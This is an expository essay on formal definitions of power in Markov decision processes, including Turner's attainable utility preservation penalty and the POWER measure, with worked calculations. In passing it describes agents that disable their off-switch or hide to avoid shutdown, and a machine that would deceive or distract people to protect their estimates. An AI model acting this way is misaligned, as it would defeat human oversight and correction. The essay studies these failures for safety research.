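# Attainable utility and average optimal value as definitions of power

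## Background: power as ability, and how a goal is given a value

Power, in one everyday sense, is the ability to achieve many different goals. Money is power in this sense because it helps with nearly anything a person might want, such as a house, a long journey or a seat in parliament. A person in chains has little power because most goals are out of reach. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) start from these two examples in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* and define power mathematically. They consider an agent, which is anything that chooses actions, such as a person or a program. For each of many goals, they take the value the agent could attain from its present position, then average over the goals to get average optimal value. A corrected version is called POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from power in the ordinary sense.

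### An ability that need not be used

Philosophers and social scientists disagree about what power is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power*, one long-running dispute is over whether to define power as getting other people to do what one wants ("power over") or as an ability or capacity to act ("power to"). Average optimal value is a definition of the second kind. Turner and colleagues link it to the dispositional view of power, for which they cite Faridun Sattarov's book *Power and Technology* (2019).

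A disposition is a property that a thing keeps even while nothing brings it out. For example, a glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody has dropped it. According to a review of *Power and Technology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sattarov uses the example of literacy, a power that a person who can read has even when asleep. By the same reasoning, a millionaire who never spends anything still has the power that comes with a million.

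Sattarov's work gives this definition less philosophical support than the citation might suggest. He is a pluralist who describes three other kinds of power alongside the dispositional one, and he does not treat the four as competing to be the one correct analysis. The passage that Turner quotes from him in a blog post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, concerns the capacity to bring about "relevant social, political, or moral outcomes" and does not mention a wide range of goals. Turner and colleagues add the wide range themselves, and it is the whole reason for taking an average.

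In *The Technological Construction of Social Power*, Brey (2007) argues that "power over" someone is a special case of "power to" bring about outcomes, because it is the power to determine what happens to that person. For example, a parent's power over a child is the power to decide whether the child gets candy or watches television. If Brey is right, a definition built on "power to" also covers the power of bosses, parents and dictators. A measure of what an agent can bring about would then already include its control over others, as long as the model of its environment includes them.

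Writers on artificial intelligence also wanted an exact definition of power, because they disagreed about whether AI systems would seek it. Some expect highly capable systems to seek power almost regardless of their goals, since power helps with most goals, while others think that this projects human instincts onto machines. The disagreement is hard to settle without a definition of power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that power plays little explicit role in the papers by Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) that started the discussion, though later writers made it central. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) explains that the question matters because people's first thought about a misbehaving machine is to switch it off, and a machine that holds on to its power would try to prevent that. A series of theorems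 seeks to put the claim that AI systems will seek power in formal terms, which requires defining power as a quantity. Thorstad criticizes these theorems in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

### States, actions and rewards

The mathematics starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of an environment in which an agent makes a series of decisions. An MDP has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. It also has transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state for every state and action. Turner's example is the video game Pac-Man, where the state is everything on the game screen. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so how Pac-Man reached a corner doesn't affect what can happen to him there.

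A much smaller environment is enough for calculations. A hall has two doors, one to a left room and one to a right room, and each door locks permanently behind the agent. This MDP has three states (the hall and the two rooms) and two actions (left and right). Each room is a terminal state, which means that the agent stays there whatever action it takes.

So far the agent has no goal. A reward function adds one by assigning each state a number that represents how well one time step in that state serves the goal. If the goal is to be in the left room, the reward is 1 for the left room and 0 for the other two states. If the right room is half as good as the left, its reward is 0.5 instead of 0. Turner and colleagues define the environment first, without rewards, so the reward function can vary while the environment stays the same. They can then keep the agent in one state and consider many goals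 in turn.

The word "reward" can mislead here because in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by trial and error, it also means the signal that adjusts the system during training. In May 2023 Turner added a warning to the top of his own post. He still considered its narrow technical claims correct, but he called its picture of the role of reward functions in reinforcement learning "cripplingly unrealistic" and the post itself "practically irrelevant to alignment" (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). This criticism is serious for predictions about trained systems, but much less so for a definition of power, which uses a reward function only to write down a goal and does not require anyone to train anything.

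### The best that an agent could do

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. With two actions and three states there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies, but starting from the hall they produce only two different behaviours, because an agent's choices inside a locked room change nothing. Turner and colleagues consider only policies that always take the same action in the same state. This restriction doesn't lower the best achievable value, because for every reward function at least one such policy is optimal.

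Rewards can arrive at different times, so the model also includes a discount rate, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. At γ = 0.5, a reward one step away counts for half as much as a reward now, and a reward two steps away counts for a quarter. At γ = 0.9, a reward seven steps away still counts for nearly half (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). An agent with γ near 1 is farsighted.

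The value of a policy π, from a state s and for a given reward function R, is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that the agent collects by following it:

V^π(s,γ) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

Here s₀ is the present state s, s₁ is the state one step later, and so on. The E stands for the expected value, that is, the average over whatever chance there is in the transitions. Optimal value is the largest such number that any policy achieves:

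V*(s,γ) = max over all policies π of V^π(s,γ)

Now take the goal of being in the left room, with γ = 0.9, and suppose that the agent is already there. It collects 1 at every step forever, so its value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … There is a quick way to add this up. After the first reward the agent faces exactly the same prospect again, one step later, so the value V must satisfy V = 1 + γV. Hence V = 1/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. (It would be 2 at γ = 0.5 and 100 at γ = 0.99.)

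An agent in the hall collects 0 reward now and can be in the left room one step later, so going left is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Going right is worth 0 for this goal. The optimal value of the hall is the larger of the two, 9. If the agent had to cross another hall first, also with reward 0, the optimal value of that hall would be 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

Transitions can be random. Suppose the floor of the hall is slippery, and an agent who heads left slides through the right-hand door one time in five. Going left then has an 80% chance of leading to a state worth 10 and a 20% chance of leading to one worth 0, so its value drops to 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) = 7.2.

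The maximum in the formula expresses the dispositional view mathematically. An agent in the hall (with a dry floor again) may go right, because it is confused or has some other goal, and then it will never collect anything for the goal of being in the left room. The optimal value of the hall for that goal is still 9. That value depends on the state, the goal, the discount rate and the environment, but not on what the agent goes on to do, just as the sleeper's ability to read does not depend on having a book open.

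### Counting visits

The formal definitions of power rely on another way to calculate the same values. This method counts the agent's visits to each state, with later visits counting for less according to the discount rate, instead of following the rewards step by step. Turner and colleagues call the resulting list of numbers, one per state, a visit distribution. If an agent starts in the hall and goes left, its one visit to the hall has full weight, and its visits to the left room count for 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. It never visits the right room, so its visit distribution is (1, 9, 0).

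Value is the sum, over all states, of this discounted visit count times the reward in that state. This gives the same result as the first formula for value because it adds the same terms, grouped by state instead of ordered by time. If transitions are random, the counts become expected counts, and nothing else changes.

| Behaviour from the hall (γ = 0.9) | Visits to hall | Visits to left room | Visits to right room | Value if only the left room pays 1 | Value if left pays 1 and right pays 0.5 |
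|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Go right | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Go left on the slippery floor | 1 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 7.2 | 8.1 |

The discounted visits in each row add up to 10, as they would under any policy. The agent is always in some state, so the probabilities of the different states add up to 1 at every step, and the step at time t contributes γᵗ to the total. The total is therefore always 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), as *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves. A policy can only change how the visits are divided among the states.

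The same object appears in other work as the occupancy measure, which *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) defines as an expected discounted number of visits. Despite its name, the visit distribution is not a probability distribution, because its entries add up to 10 here and not to 1. Multiplying by 1−γ makes them add up to 1, and *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) uses this rescaled version, in which each entry is a discounted frequency. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also rescales, and it starts the count one step later, which leaves out the present state's reward. These choices can erase a difference between two positions. For the goal of being in the left room, the plain formula gives 9 for the hall and 10 for the left room, but with the later start and the rescaling both are worth exactly 1. POWER makes the same two adjustments.

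The environment and the discount rate determine which visit distributions are available from a state, and the goal determines only the rewards that multiply them. One can therefore find the optimal value for a new goal by multiplying each visit distribution on the same list by the new rewards and taking the largest result. Turner and colleagues treat this list as the formal counterpart of the agent's options. The list has two entries from the hall, (1, 9, 0) and (1, 0, 9), and one from inside the left room, (0, 10, 0). The optimal value in the left room is therefore ten times that room's own reward for every goal.

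An agent can also be better able to achieve some goals than others. One of the environments that Turner and colleagues draw has a state where the agent can either stay or move to a neighbouring state, from which it must come straight back. Staying gives 10 discounted visits to the first state, again at γ = 0.9. Going back and forth gives about 5.26 to the first and 4.74 to the second. If the agent's goal gives a reward of 1 only in the first state, it can get 10. If the reward is only in the second state, the most it can get is about 4.74, less than half as much, because it can be there only every other step.

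Optimal value assigns a number to each pair of a state and a goal. For a single goal, this number is what the literature calls attainable utility, assuming the agent acts as well as possible. The values for one goal are not enough to determine which of two positions has more power. If the goal is to be in the left room, the locked left room has a value of 10 and the hall 9, so the prisoner is slightly better off than the person in the hall, who still has a choice. If the goal is to be in the right room, the prisoner has 0 and the person in the hall still has 9. If the goal gives a reward of 1 in every state, both have 10. Most people would say that the person in the hall has more power, but they could not conclude this from any one of these goals. A measure of ability in general therefore needs a rule for combining the values for separate goals into a single number.

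## Attainable utility: ability with respect to one goal

Attainable utility is how well an agent can achieve its goal from its current situation. Turner built an account of impact on this idea in *Reframing Impact* (2019), a series of largely hand-drawn essays that he posted on the forum LessWrong under the name TurnTrout. He begins by asking why some events strike people as a big deal and others don't, and later introduces power as part of the answer.

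In the essays, attainable utility is the agent's own estimate of how well things could go. Someone with a free Saturday might consider resting at home, buying groceries or going for a hike, and judge how good the day could be. This estimate depends on what they believe, so if they haven't heard that the trail is closed, their attainable utility is still high. Optimal value does not depend on the agent's beliefs. Turner treats it as the technical counterpart of attainable utility, though he notes that a person's own estimate is more like a forecast of what they will actually achieve.

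Turner's central claim, stated in *Attainable Utility Theory*, is that an event matters to an agent when it changes the agent's attainable utility. One of his examples is a maze in which the only goal is to reach a gray tile, and the tile becomes unreachable. A reader objected that losing the tile could upset him only if he had expected to reach it. Turner agreed that the loss feels like a setback only to someone who understands the rules of the maze, and admitted that he had left the rules out.

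### Why not measure how much the world has changed?

The obvious alternative, measuring an event's impact by how much it changes the world, can miss serious events and exaggerate harmless ones. Turner once thought that impact was mostly a matter of objects changing their identity, as when a vase becomes a red vase. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), he lists cases that this rule gets wrong. Losing one's keys, failing a critical test and being locked in a room are all serious, yet every object involved is still what it was. Jumbling a great many stars that nobody could ever reach, on the other hand, would change the state of the world enormously without making anybody worse off.

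Turner also argues that a measure of change depends on how one describes the world, but the feeling that something matters does not. He asks readers to imagine receiving a $20,000 bonus while having no idea what anything is made of, and predicts that it would feel just as big as it does to someone who knows about atoms. This argument is weaker than the examples of the keys and the stars because it rests on introspection, whereas one can check the mismatch in those examples without consulting anyone's feelings.

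Ricardo Meneghin, a commenter, defended measures based on states. He pointed out that the stars count as a huge change only in a complete description of the universe, which no agent has. In his view, a useful agent keeps a simplified picture that ignores the air molecules it displaces and gives a lot of weight to humans, so the amount of change in that picture would be a reasonable measure of impact. This reply works only if the agent gives weight to the things people care about, and the weights then come from somebody's goals. Turner anticipated this reply in his essay, where he wrote that weighting states by how much we care about them is attainable utility "with extra steps".

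### Is the claim a tautology?

One reader of *Attainable Utility Theory* struggled to see how its claim could avoid being tautological. The reader argued that if "a big deal" just means something that affects whether people get what they want, then nothing else can be a big deal. Turner agreed that the claim is tautological but thought it worth making, because almost all earlier writing about the impact of AI systems had discussed vases and changes to the environment without acknowledging that people want a system to leave them able to get what they want.

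Another reader, Slider, offered the case of a taxi driver. A customer's choice of destination greatly affects what the driver does next, but no address is better or worse than another. Turner answered that the driver has learned something, but that their attainable utility is unchanged. He gave a similar answer to a reader who imagined a distant planet, beyond anyone's influence, on which joy and suffering exactly cancel out, and who thought its destruction would still feel like a big deal. Turner said it wouldn't feel that way to him, but conceded that he was referring to a feeling that other people might identify differently.

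These replies are not fully consistent. The taxi and planet examples can count against the claim only if it describes human psychology, and in that case Turner's own reactions are weak evidence. If the claim is true by definition, there is no need to ask how the examples feel. A definition of ability doesn't need to describe psychology, though, and for that purpose the claim gives the right result in the taxi case. Hearing the address changes the driver's plan but not the driver's ability to do the job.

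Slider also wrote that news can be bad without changing what one should do, which is more awkward for such a definition. Suppose someone wants sunshine tomorrow and learns that it will rain. Their attainable utility falls, even though they could never have changed the weather. Attainable utility and optimal value both count good luck together with ability, because they add up everything that will go well for the goal, including what would have gone well without the agent.

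### Whose goal, and how many?

The same event can raise one agent's attainable utility and lower another's. In one of Turner's drawings, the sea floods a forest, making survival harder for the deer and easier for the fish. The effect also depends on the goal. A cook who loses her sense of smell is much less able to achieve her goal of running a good restaurant, but she is just as able to help her daughter achieve hers of getting to school on time, because she can still drive. Across a broad set of goals, including cooking, driving, gardening and learning Portuguese, the cook has lost a little ability.

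Of these, only ability across a set of goals could be a measure of power in general. A measure based on a single goal, whether the agent's own or somebody else's, could rank the prisoner in the locked left room above the person in the hall. Turner makes a related distinction between "value impact", which matters only to agents with goals much like one's own, and "objective impact", which matters to agents in general. News that people on a faraway planet are suffering is bad for anyone who cares about people but irrelevant to an imaginary creature that only wants pebbles, while a windfall of money helps them both.

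The distinction matters in practice to anyone who wants to build a machine that leaves people's abilities intact. In the comments on TurnTrout's essay on world states, riceissa pointed out that a machine would need a detailed understanding of human values to work out its impact on people. John Wentworth found a problem with using the agent's own estimate: people can care about things that don't exist, such as the happiness of ghosts, and a machine that protects their estimate of how well things can go has a reason to deceive them. Turner agreed and gave a worse case. If a driver is heading for a cliff and hasn't noticed, the machine would do best to distract the driver, because noticing would lower the driver's estimate.

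Turner avoids both problems by having the machine monitor its own ability to achieve a set of goals, an ability calculated from the environment. In 2021, on his AI safety research podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan questioned using the machine's ability rather than a person's. He said that when a robot breaks someone's vase, the loss seems to be the owner's and not the robot's. Turner replied that a human's possible actions are hard to write down, while a robot's are known. He added that if people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, then there is a limit to how much people can lose. He granted that the two abilities can differ, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner.

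### A penalty for changing what one can do

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed the method before the essays appeared. The method is meant for cases where designers give an agent a flawed reward function and correct it later. Correction comes too late if the agent has already broken expensive factory equipment. The agent therefore has a primary goal, which is its main task, and a set of auxiliary goals that it doesn't have to achieve. It loses reward whenever an action changes how well it could achieve the auxiliary goals.

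The formula needs one more piece of notation. Q_R(s,a) is the value, for goal R, of taking action a in state s and then following the best policy for R. The environment must also contain an action ∅, which means doing nothing. With auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, the penalty for an action is

PENALTY(s,a) = Σᵢ | Q_Rᵢ(s,a) − Q_Rᵢ(s,∅) |

The vertical bars remove the sign, so a gain counts the same as a loss. The agent then maximizes an adjusted reward:

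R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ × PENALTY(s,a) / SCALE(s)

Here R is the primary reward function. The designer chooses λ (lambda), and larger values make the agent more cautious. SCALE(s) is the sum of the values Q_Rᵢ(s,∅), which is the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing now.

In an invented example, a robot is in a room with a crate. Its first auxiliary goal is to have the crate by the window, and its second is to be in the storeroom. If it does nothing, each goal has an attainable value of 8, so SCALE is 16.

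| Action | Value for "crate by the window" | Value for "robot in the storeroom" | Penalty | Penalty ÷ scale | Average of the two values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Walk around the crate | 7 | 7 | 2 | 0.125 | 7 |
| Shove the crate into a corner for good | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Fetch a trolley | 12 | 12 | 8 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Push the crate towards the window, away from the storeroom | 12 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 8 |

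Suppose the robot's primary goal is to cross the room. Shoving the crate aside is quicker and earns 1, while walking around it earns 0.9. Without a penalty, the robot shoves the crate. With λ = 0.67, shoving is worth 1 − 0.67 × 0.5 ≈ 0.67 and walking around is worth 0.9 − 0.67 × 0.125 ≈ 0.82, so the robot walks around. If λ is below about 0.27, the robot still shoves the crate.

Dividing by the scale makes the result independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. If a designer multiplied every auxiliary reward by 100, the same behaviour would be optimal for each goal, but the penalty would be 100 times as large. The scale grows by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Adding a constant does change the ratio. Adding 1 to every auxiliary reward leaves the optimal behaviour the same, but at γ = 0.9 it adds 10 to every value in the table. The penalty for shoving the crate is still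 8, but the scale is now 36, so the ratio falls from 0.5 to about 0.22. Turner and colleagues prove that neither change affects the adjusted reward if one divides by the penalty of some mild action instead, though their experiments used the total.

The penalty includes gains, even though nobody minds if a robot becomes better at what people want, to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. An agent that people have switched off can achieve hardly anything, so if doing nothing leads to shutdown, avoiding it increases the agent's ability to achieve nearly every auxiliary goal. A penalty for losses alone would not deter the agent from hiding in the factory.

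### The gridworld tests

For each trial in the experiments, Turner and colleagues drew random auxiliary reward functions, 30 by default, that gave every state a number between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67. None of these functions singled out crates or people. The environments were gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time, and each contained one side effect to avoid: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off-switch, rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

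The full method avoided the side effect in all five environments, while an ordinary learning agent avoided it in two. A version that penalized only losses disabled the off-switch, as expected from the shutdown argument. Relative reachability, an earlier method by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, penalizes making states harder to reach. It failed the off-switch and vase tests. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it also penalized gains and compared each action with doing nothing at that moment, so its failures are not evidence that attainable utility is a better quantity to preserve than reachability.

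The full method also looked several steps ahead, and a simpler version without this feature failed the off-switch test. It failed because staying on is still attainable if the agent does nothing now but could disable the switch at the next step, so disabling it now seems to change very little. In the paper's example, the penalty is only 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1−γ), or 250 at γ = 0.996. The full method avoids this problem by comparing the agent's abilities after several steps of inaction, by which time the shutdown has happened.

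Using doing nothing as the standard of comparison can discourage an agent from preventing harm that its earlier action would cause. On AXRP, Filan raised an example from Krakovna's work in which a robot opens a door to go out, and the wind will then break a vase unless the robot closes the door. Once the door is open, closing it changes what the robot can do compared with standing still, so the penalty discourages closing it. Turner said he knew of no clean solution.

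A follow-up, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), applied the method to SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life in which small disturbances spread. Values for purely random goals would have been too hard to learn there, so it used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from the agent's observations during random exploration. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt the penalty for language-model agents. They name three limits of the original: it needs the optimal values for every auxiliary goal, it gives no principled way to set λ, and it offers no guarantee about how often harm occurs.

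### From a penalty to a measure of power

The success of random goals was puzzling. As few as five were enough in the crate environment, though none of them were related to the designers' wishes. If the ability to achieve one goal were unrelated to the ability to achieve another, one would expect to need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to protect the right thing. Turner and colleagues concluded that these abilities tend to rise and fall together. On AXRP, Turner gave everyday reasons to expect this. A dead agent can't achieve either of two goals, and an agent that becomes faster can probably achieve both more easily. But he also said that he had no formal explanation in 2019 and started working through small MDPs to find one. That work led to *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* and its definition of power.

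In an early post on the method, Turner described the penalty as capturing shifts in power. The later essays of *Reframing Impact* make this the main idea. They describe an idealized agent that receives reward for its task, minus an amount that depends on how much its actions change its power. Turner distinguishes this ideal from any formula he had tested. But in his dissertation, he writes that he has no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

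The penalty and the change in power are closely related but not equal. If power is the average of the attainable values, then fetching the trolley raises the robot's power from 8 to 12 and shoving the crate into the corner lowers it to 4. Both actions have a penalty of 8, so the penalty doesn't distinguish a gain in power from a loss. Pushing the crate towards the window also has a penalty of 8, but it leaves the average unchanged because the robot gets better at one goal and worse at the other by the same amount. The average can never change by more than the penalty divided by the number of goals, so a small penalty guarantees a small change in average ability, but a large penalty doesn't guarantee a large one.

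To turn the penalty into a measure of power, we therefore have to remove the absolute value and the comparison with doing nothing, and keep the values themselves. The random goals can stay, because thirty randomly drawn reward functions are a sample from a reward distribution, and the mean of the agent's optimal values for them estimates its average optimal value.

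## From average optimal value to POWER

An average over thirty random goals depends on which thirty happened to come up. Average optimal value removes this element of luck by using the whole reward distribution. For a state s, a discount rate γ and a reward distribution D, Turner and colleagues define it as

V*_D(s,γ) = E[ V*_R(s,γ) ], with R drawn from D

Here V*_R is the optimal value for one goal, R. The agent uses the best policy for each goal, which may differ between goals, and the optimal values are then averaged. Turner and colleagues require all rewards to lie between fixed lower and upper limits so that the average is guaranteed to exist. Without such limits it might not, since some unbounded distributions, such as the Cauchy distribution, have no mean.

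The main example uses IID rewards that are uniform between 0 and 1. Each state's reward is as likely to be 0.13 as 0.87, and one state's reward gives no information about another's.

The calculations below use the fact that the largest of k numbers drawn from this distribution is k/(k+1) on average. If k random points are placed on a line from 0 to 1, they divide it into k+1 gaps. By symmetry, the gaps all have the same average length, 1/(k+1). The largest point is one gap below 1, so its average position is 1 − 1/(k+1) = k/(k+1). That gives 1/2 for one number, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three.

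In the earlier example of the hall with two doors that lock behind the agent, with γ = 0.9, an agent in the hall collects the hall's reward once and then the better room's reward with a total weight of 9, whatever the goal. Its average optimal value is 0.5 + 9 × 2/3 = 6.5. A prisoner in the left room collects that room's reward with a total weight of 10, so its average optimal value is 10 × 0.5 = 5. The agent in the hall now has the higher value, as most people would expect, although the prisoner had the higher value for the single goal of being in the left room.

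### Two faults

Turner and colleagues point out two problems with average optimal value as a measure of power. One is that it includes the reward for the agent's current state, which no policy can change. Suppose two waiting rooms each have a single door that leads into the hall and locks behind the agent. The first room has comfortable chairs and gives a reward of 1 for every goal, while the second gives 0. The first room's average optimal value is higher by exactly 1. But the agent has the same options from the next step onwards in either room, so it would be odd to say that it has more power in the first.

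The other problem is that average optimal value usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The agent's discounted visits add up to 10 at γ = 0.9 but to 1,000 at γ = 0.999. The hall's average optimal value therefore rises from 6.5 to 666.5, and the locked room's from 5 to 500. The prisoner hasn't gained any abilities, and the value is larger only because distant steps count for more. In the limit both values are infinite, so they can't be used to compare the two positions for a perfectly farsighted agent.

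### The correction

POWER fixes both problems:

POWER(s,γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × E[ V*_R(s,γ) − R(s) ], with R drawn from D

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present step, so the two waiting rooms become equal. The remaining visits have a total weight of γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ), which is 9 at γ = 0.9. Multiplying by (1−γ)/γ makes this total 1 and prevents the growth.

The 1−γ in the factor stops the divergence, and the 1/γ makes up for the subtraction, after which every remaining term contains at least one γ. Without the 1/γ, the weights would add up to γ instead of 1. At γ = 0.1, the hall would then score about 0.067 instead of 0.667, and a shortsighted agent would seem to have almost no power only because the 1/γ was missing.

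POWER is therefore a weighted average of future rewards under the best policy for each goal, averaged again over the goals. The next step has weight 1−γ, the step after it (1−γ)γ, and so on. At γ = 0.9, the first three weights are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081. Since the weights add up to 1, POWER is on the same scale as the rewards. If every reward is between 0 and 1, so is POWER.

| γ | Hall: average optimal value | Locked room: average optimal value | Hall: POWER | Locked room: POWER |
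|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 5 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 66.5 | 50 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 666.5 | 500 | 0.667 | 0.5 |

The rescaling never changes which of two states ranks higher at a given γ, because it multiplies both values by the same factor. The subtraction can change the order, but only if the states differ in their own expected reward, as the two waiting rooms do. With IID rewards, every state has the same expected reward. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) therefore note in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, an early version of the paper, that average optimal value and POWER always rank states in the same order under their IID assumption. In that setting, the correction makes the numbers easier to interpret but doesn't change how states compare at a fixed discount rate.

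The subtraction also removes only one step of reward that the agent can't control. A prisoner in a locked room can't control the reward at any later step either, yet still has a POWER of 1/2. The 2019 version proves that, for its IID rewards, the lowest possible POWER is the expected reward of a single state, and that a state has this minimum exactly when only one future is possible from it. On the uniform scale, a POWER of 0.5 therefore means the agent has no choice, and the hall's 0.667 is only 0.167 above the minimum.

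The formula doesn't work at γ = 0, where it divides by zero, or at γ = 1, where optimal value can be infinite. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes smoothly enough with γ to have a limit at both points, and they use those limits as its values there.

### The same quantity, one step later

There is a second way to write POWER that shows more clearly what it measures. Under the best policy, the value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the best action leads:

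V*_R(s,γ) = R(s) + γ × max over actions a of E[ V*_R(s′,γ) ]

This is the Bellman equation, with s′ as the next state. The expectation covers any chance in the transition from s to s′. Subtracting R(s) from both sides, dividing by γ, multiplying by 1−γ and averaging over goals gives

POWER(s,γ) = (1−γ) × E over R of ( max over actions a of E[ V*_R(s′,γ) ] )

POWER measures how well the agent can do from the next step onward, averaged over goals, if it makes the best first move for each goal. The present state affects POWER only by determining which moves are available. Two states with the same exits therefore have the same POWER, whatever their own rewards. For example, the two waiting rooms have equal POWER because each has only one exit, to the hall.

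When the agent can't fully control where it goes, the inner expectation makes POWER depend on how reliably it can steer as well as on where it might end up. Suppose the hall floor is slippery, so the agent goes through the wrong door one time in five, whichever door it heads for. For each goal it heads for the better room and gets 0.8 times that room's reward plus 0.2 times the other's. The better of two uniform rewards is 2/3 on average and the worse is 1/3, so the POWER of the hall falls from 0.667 to 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. If the floor were so slippery that each door was equally likely whatever the agent did, the hall's POWER would be 1/2, the same as the prisoner's. The agent could still reach both rooms, but it could no longer choose between them.

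### Three positions compared

Turner and colleagues illustrate the definition with three states, again using uniform IID rewards.

- The first is a terminal state, or dead end.
- The second, which we can call the base, is the state described earlier where the agent can stay or make one-step visits to a neighbour.
- The third also has a neighbour, but here the agent can stay in either place for as long as it likes.

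In the simplest case, the dead end, the agent collects the same reward r at every step, so its optimal value is r/(1−γ). Subtracting r leaves γr/(1−γ), and multiplying by (1−γ)/γ gives r. The average of r is 1/2, so the POWER of the dead end is 1/2 at every discount rate.

From the state with two places to stay, the agent can be in the better place from the next step onwards, whatever the goal. The weighted average of its future rewards is then the larger of the two places' rewards, so the state's POWER is 2/3 at every discount rate.

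The base takes more work. Let x be its reward and y its neighbour's. An agent at the base has two possible behaviours. If it stays, all its future rewards are x, so their weighted average is x. If it alternates, it collects y at the next step, x at the one after, then y again, and so on. The steps with reward y have a total weight of

(1−γ)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (1−γ)/(1−γ²) = 1/(1+γ)

The steps with reward x have the remaining weight, γ/(1+γ). Alternating is therefore worth (y + γx)/(1+γ). To compare the two behaviours, write the value of staying as (x + γx)/(1+γ), which is just x again. The two expressions differ only in their first term, so the agent should alternate if y is greater than x and stay otherwise. Its best result for a given goal is

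(max(x,y) + γx)/(1+γ)

The average of max(x,y) is 2/3 and the average of x is 1/2, so the POWER of the base is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ).

| State | POWER at γ = 0 | POWER at γ = 0.5 | POWER at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Base, with a neighbour it can only visit | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 11/18 ≈ 0.611 | 7/12 ≈ 0.583 |
| Two places to stay | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

At γ = 0, only the next step counts. The agent can spend that step in either state, so the base is as good as if the agent could stay in either one. At γ = 1, near and distant steps count equally. On half of its steps, the agent can get the better of the two rewards, which averages 2/3. On the other half, it gets the base's reward, which averages 1/2. The overall average is (2/3 + 1/2)/2 = 7/12.

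The loss comes from goals that give the neighbour a higher reward than the base. If the base has a reward of 0.8 and the neighbour 0.2, the agent stays at the base and gets 0.8. If the rewards are swapped, it alternates between the two, which at γ = 0.5 is worth (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2)/1.5 = 0.6. An agent that could stay in either state would get 0.8 for both goals. POWER is therefore lower when the agent can reach a good state but can't stay there, a difference that a count of reachable states would miss.

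The order of the three states is the same at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. The dead end comes last and the state with two places to stay comes first, which agrees with most people's intuition. But this agreement depends on the reward distribution. If the distribution gives reward only for being in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER.

### How large POWER can get

A hall with k doors, each leading to its own terminal state, has a POWER of k/(k+1), because the agent can walk straight into the best of the k rooms. If the rooms are further away, the agent also collects rewards on the way there. Suppose a lobby has a single door into a hall with four locking rooms. An agent in the lobby spends the next step in the hall, which has an average reward of 1/2, and every later step in the best of the four rooms, which has an average reward of 4/5. The POWER of the lobby is

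(1−γ) × 1/2 + γ × 4/5

This is 0.65 at γ = 0.5, 0.77 at γ = 0.9 and 0.797 at γ = 0.99. The 2019 version proves more generally that POWER at the start of a forced wait of ℓ steps is 1−γ^ℓ times the expected reward of one state plus γ^ℓ times the POWER of the state at the end of the wait.

As γ approaches 1, the rewards an agent collects before reaching a terminal state matter less. If it always reaches one within n steps, the earlier steps have a total weight of at most 1−γⁿ, which shrinks to zero. In the limit, only the terminal state's reward matters, so k reachable terminal states give a value of k/(k+1) however far away they are. This assumes that the agent can reach each of them with certainty and can't stay anywhere else forever, since a loop it could stay in would count as another option.

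Each extra room adds less than the one before. The second adds 1/6, or about 0.167, while the hundredth adds about 0.0001. Uniform rewards can't exceed 1, so an agent that already has 99 rooms to choose from can nearly always find one with a reward close to 1.

For any bounded reward distribution, POWER has an upper limit:

POWER(s,γ) ≤ E[ max over all states of R ]

A policy can at best collect the highest reward in the environment at every step, so V*_R(s′,γ) is at most that reward divided by 1−γ. The second formula for POWER multiplies this value by 1−γ, so the product is at most the highest reward. Averaging this bound over goals gives the limit. With uniform IID rewards and n states, the limit is n/(n+1).

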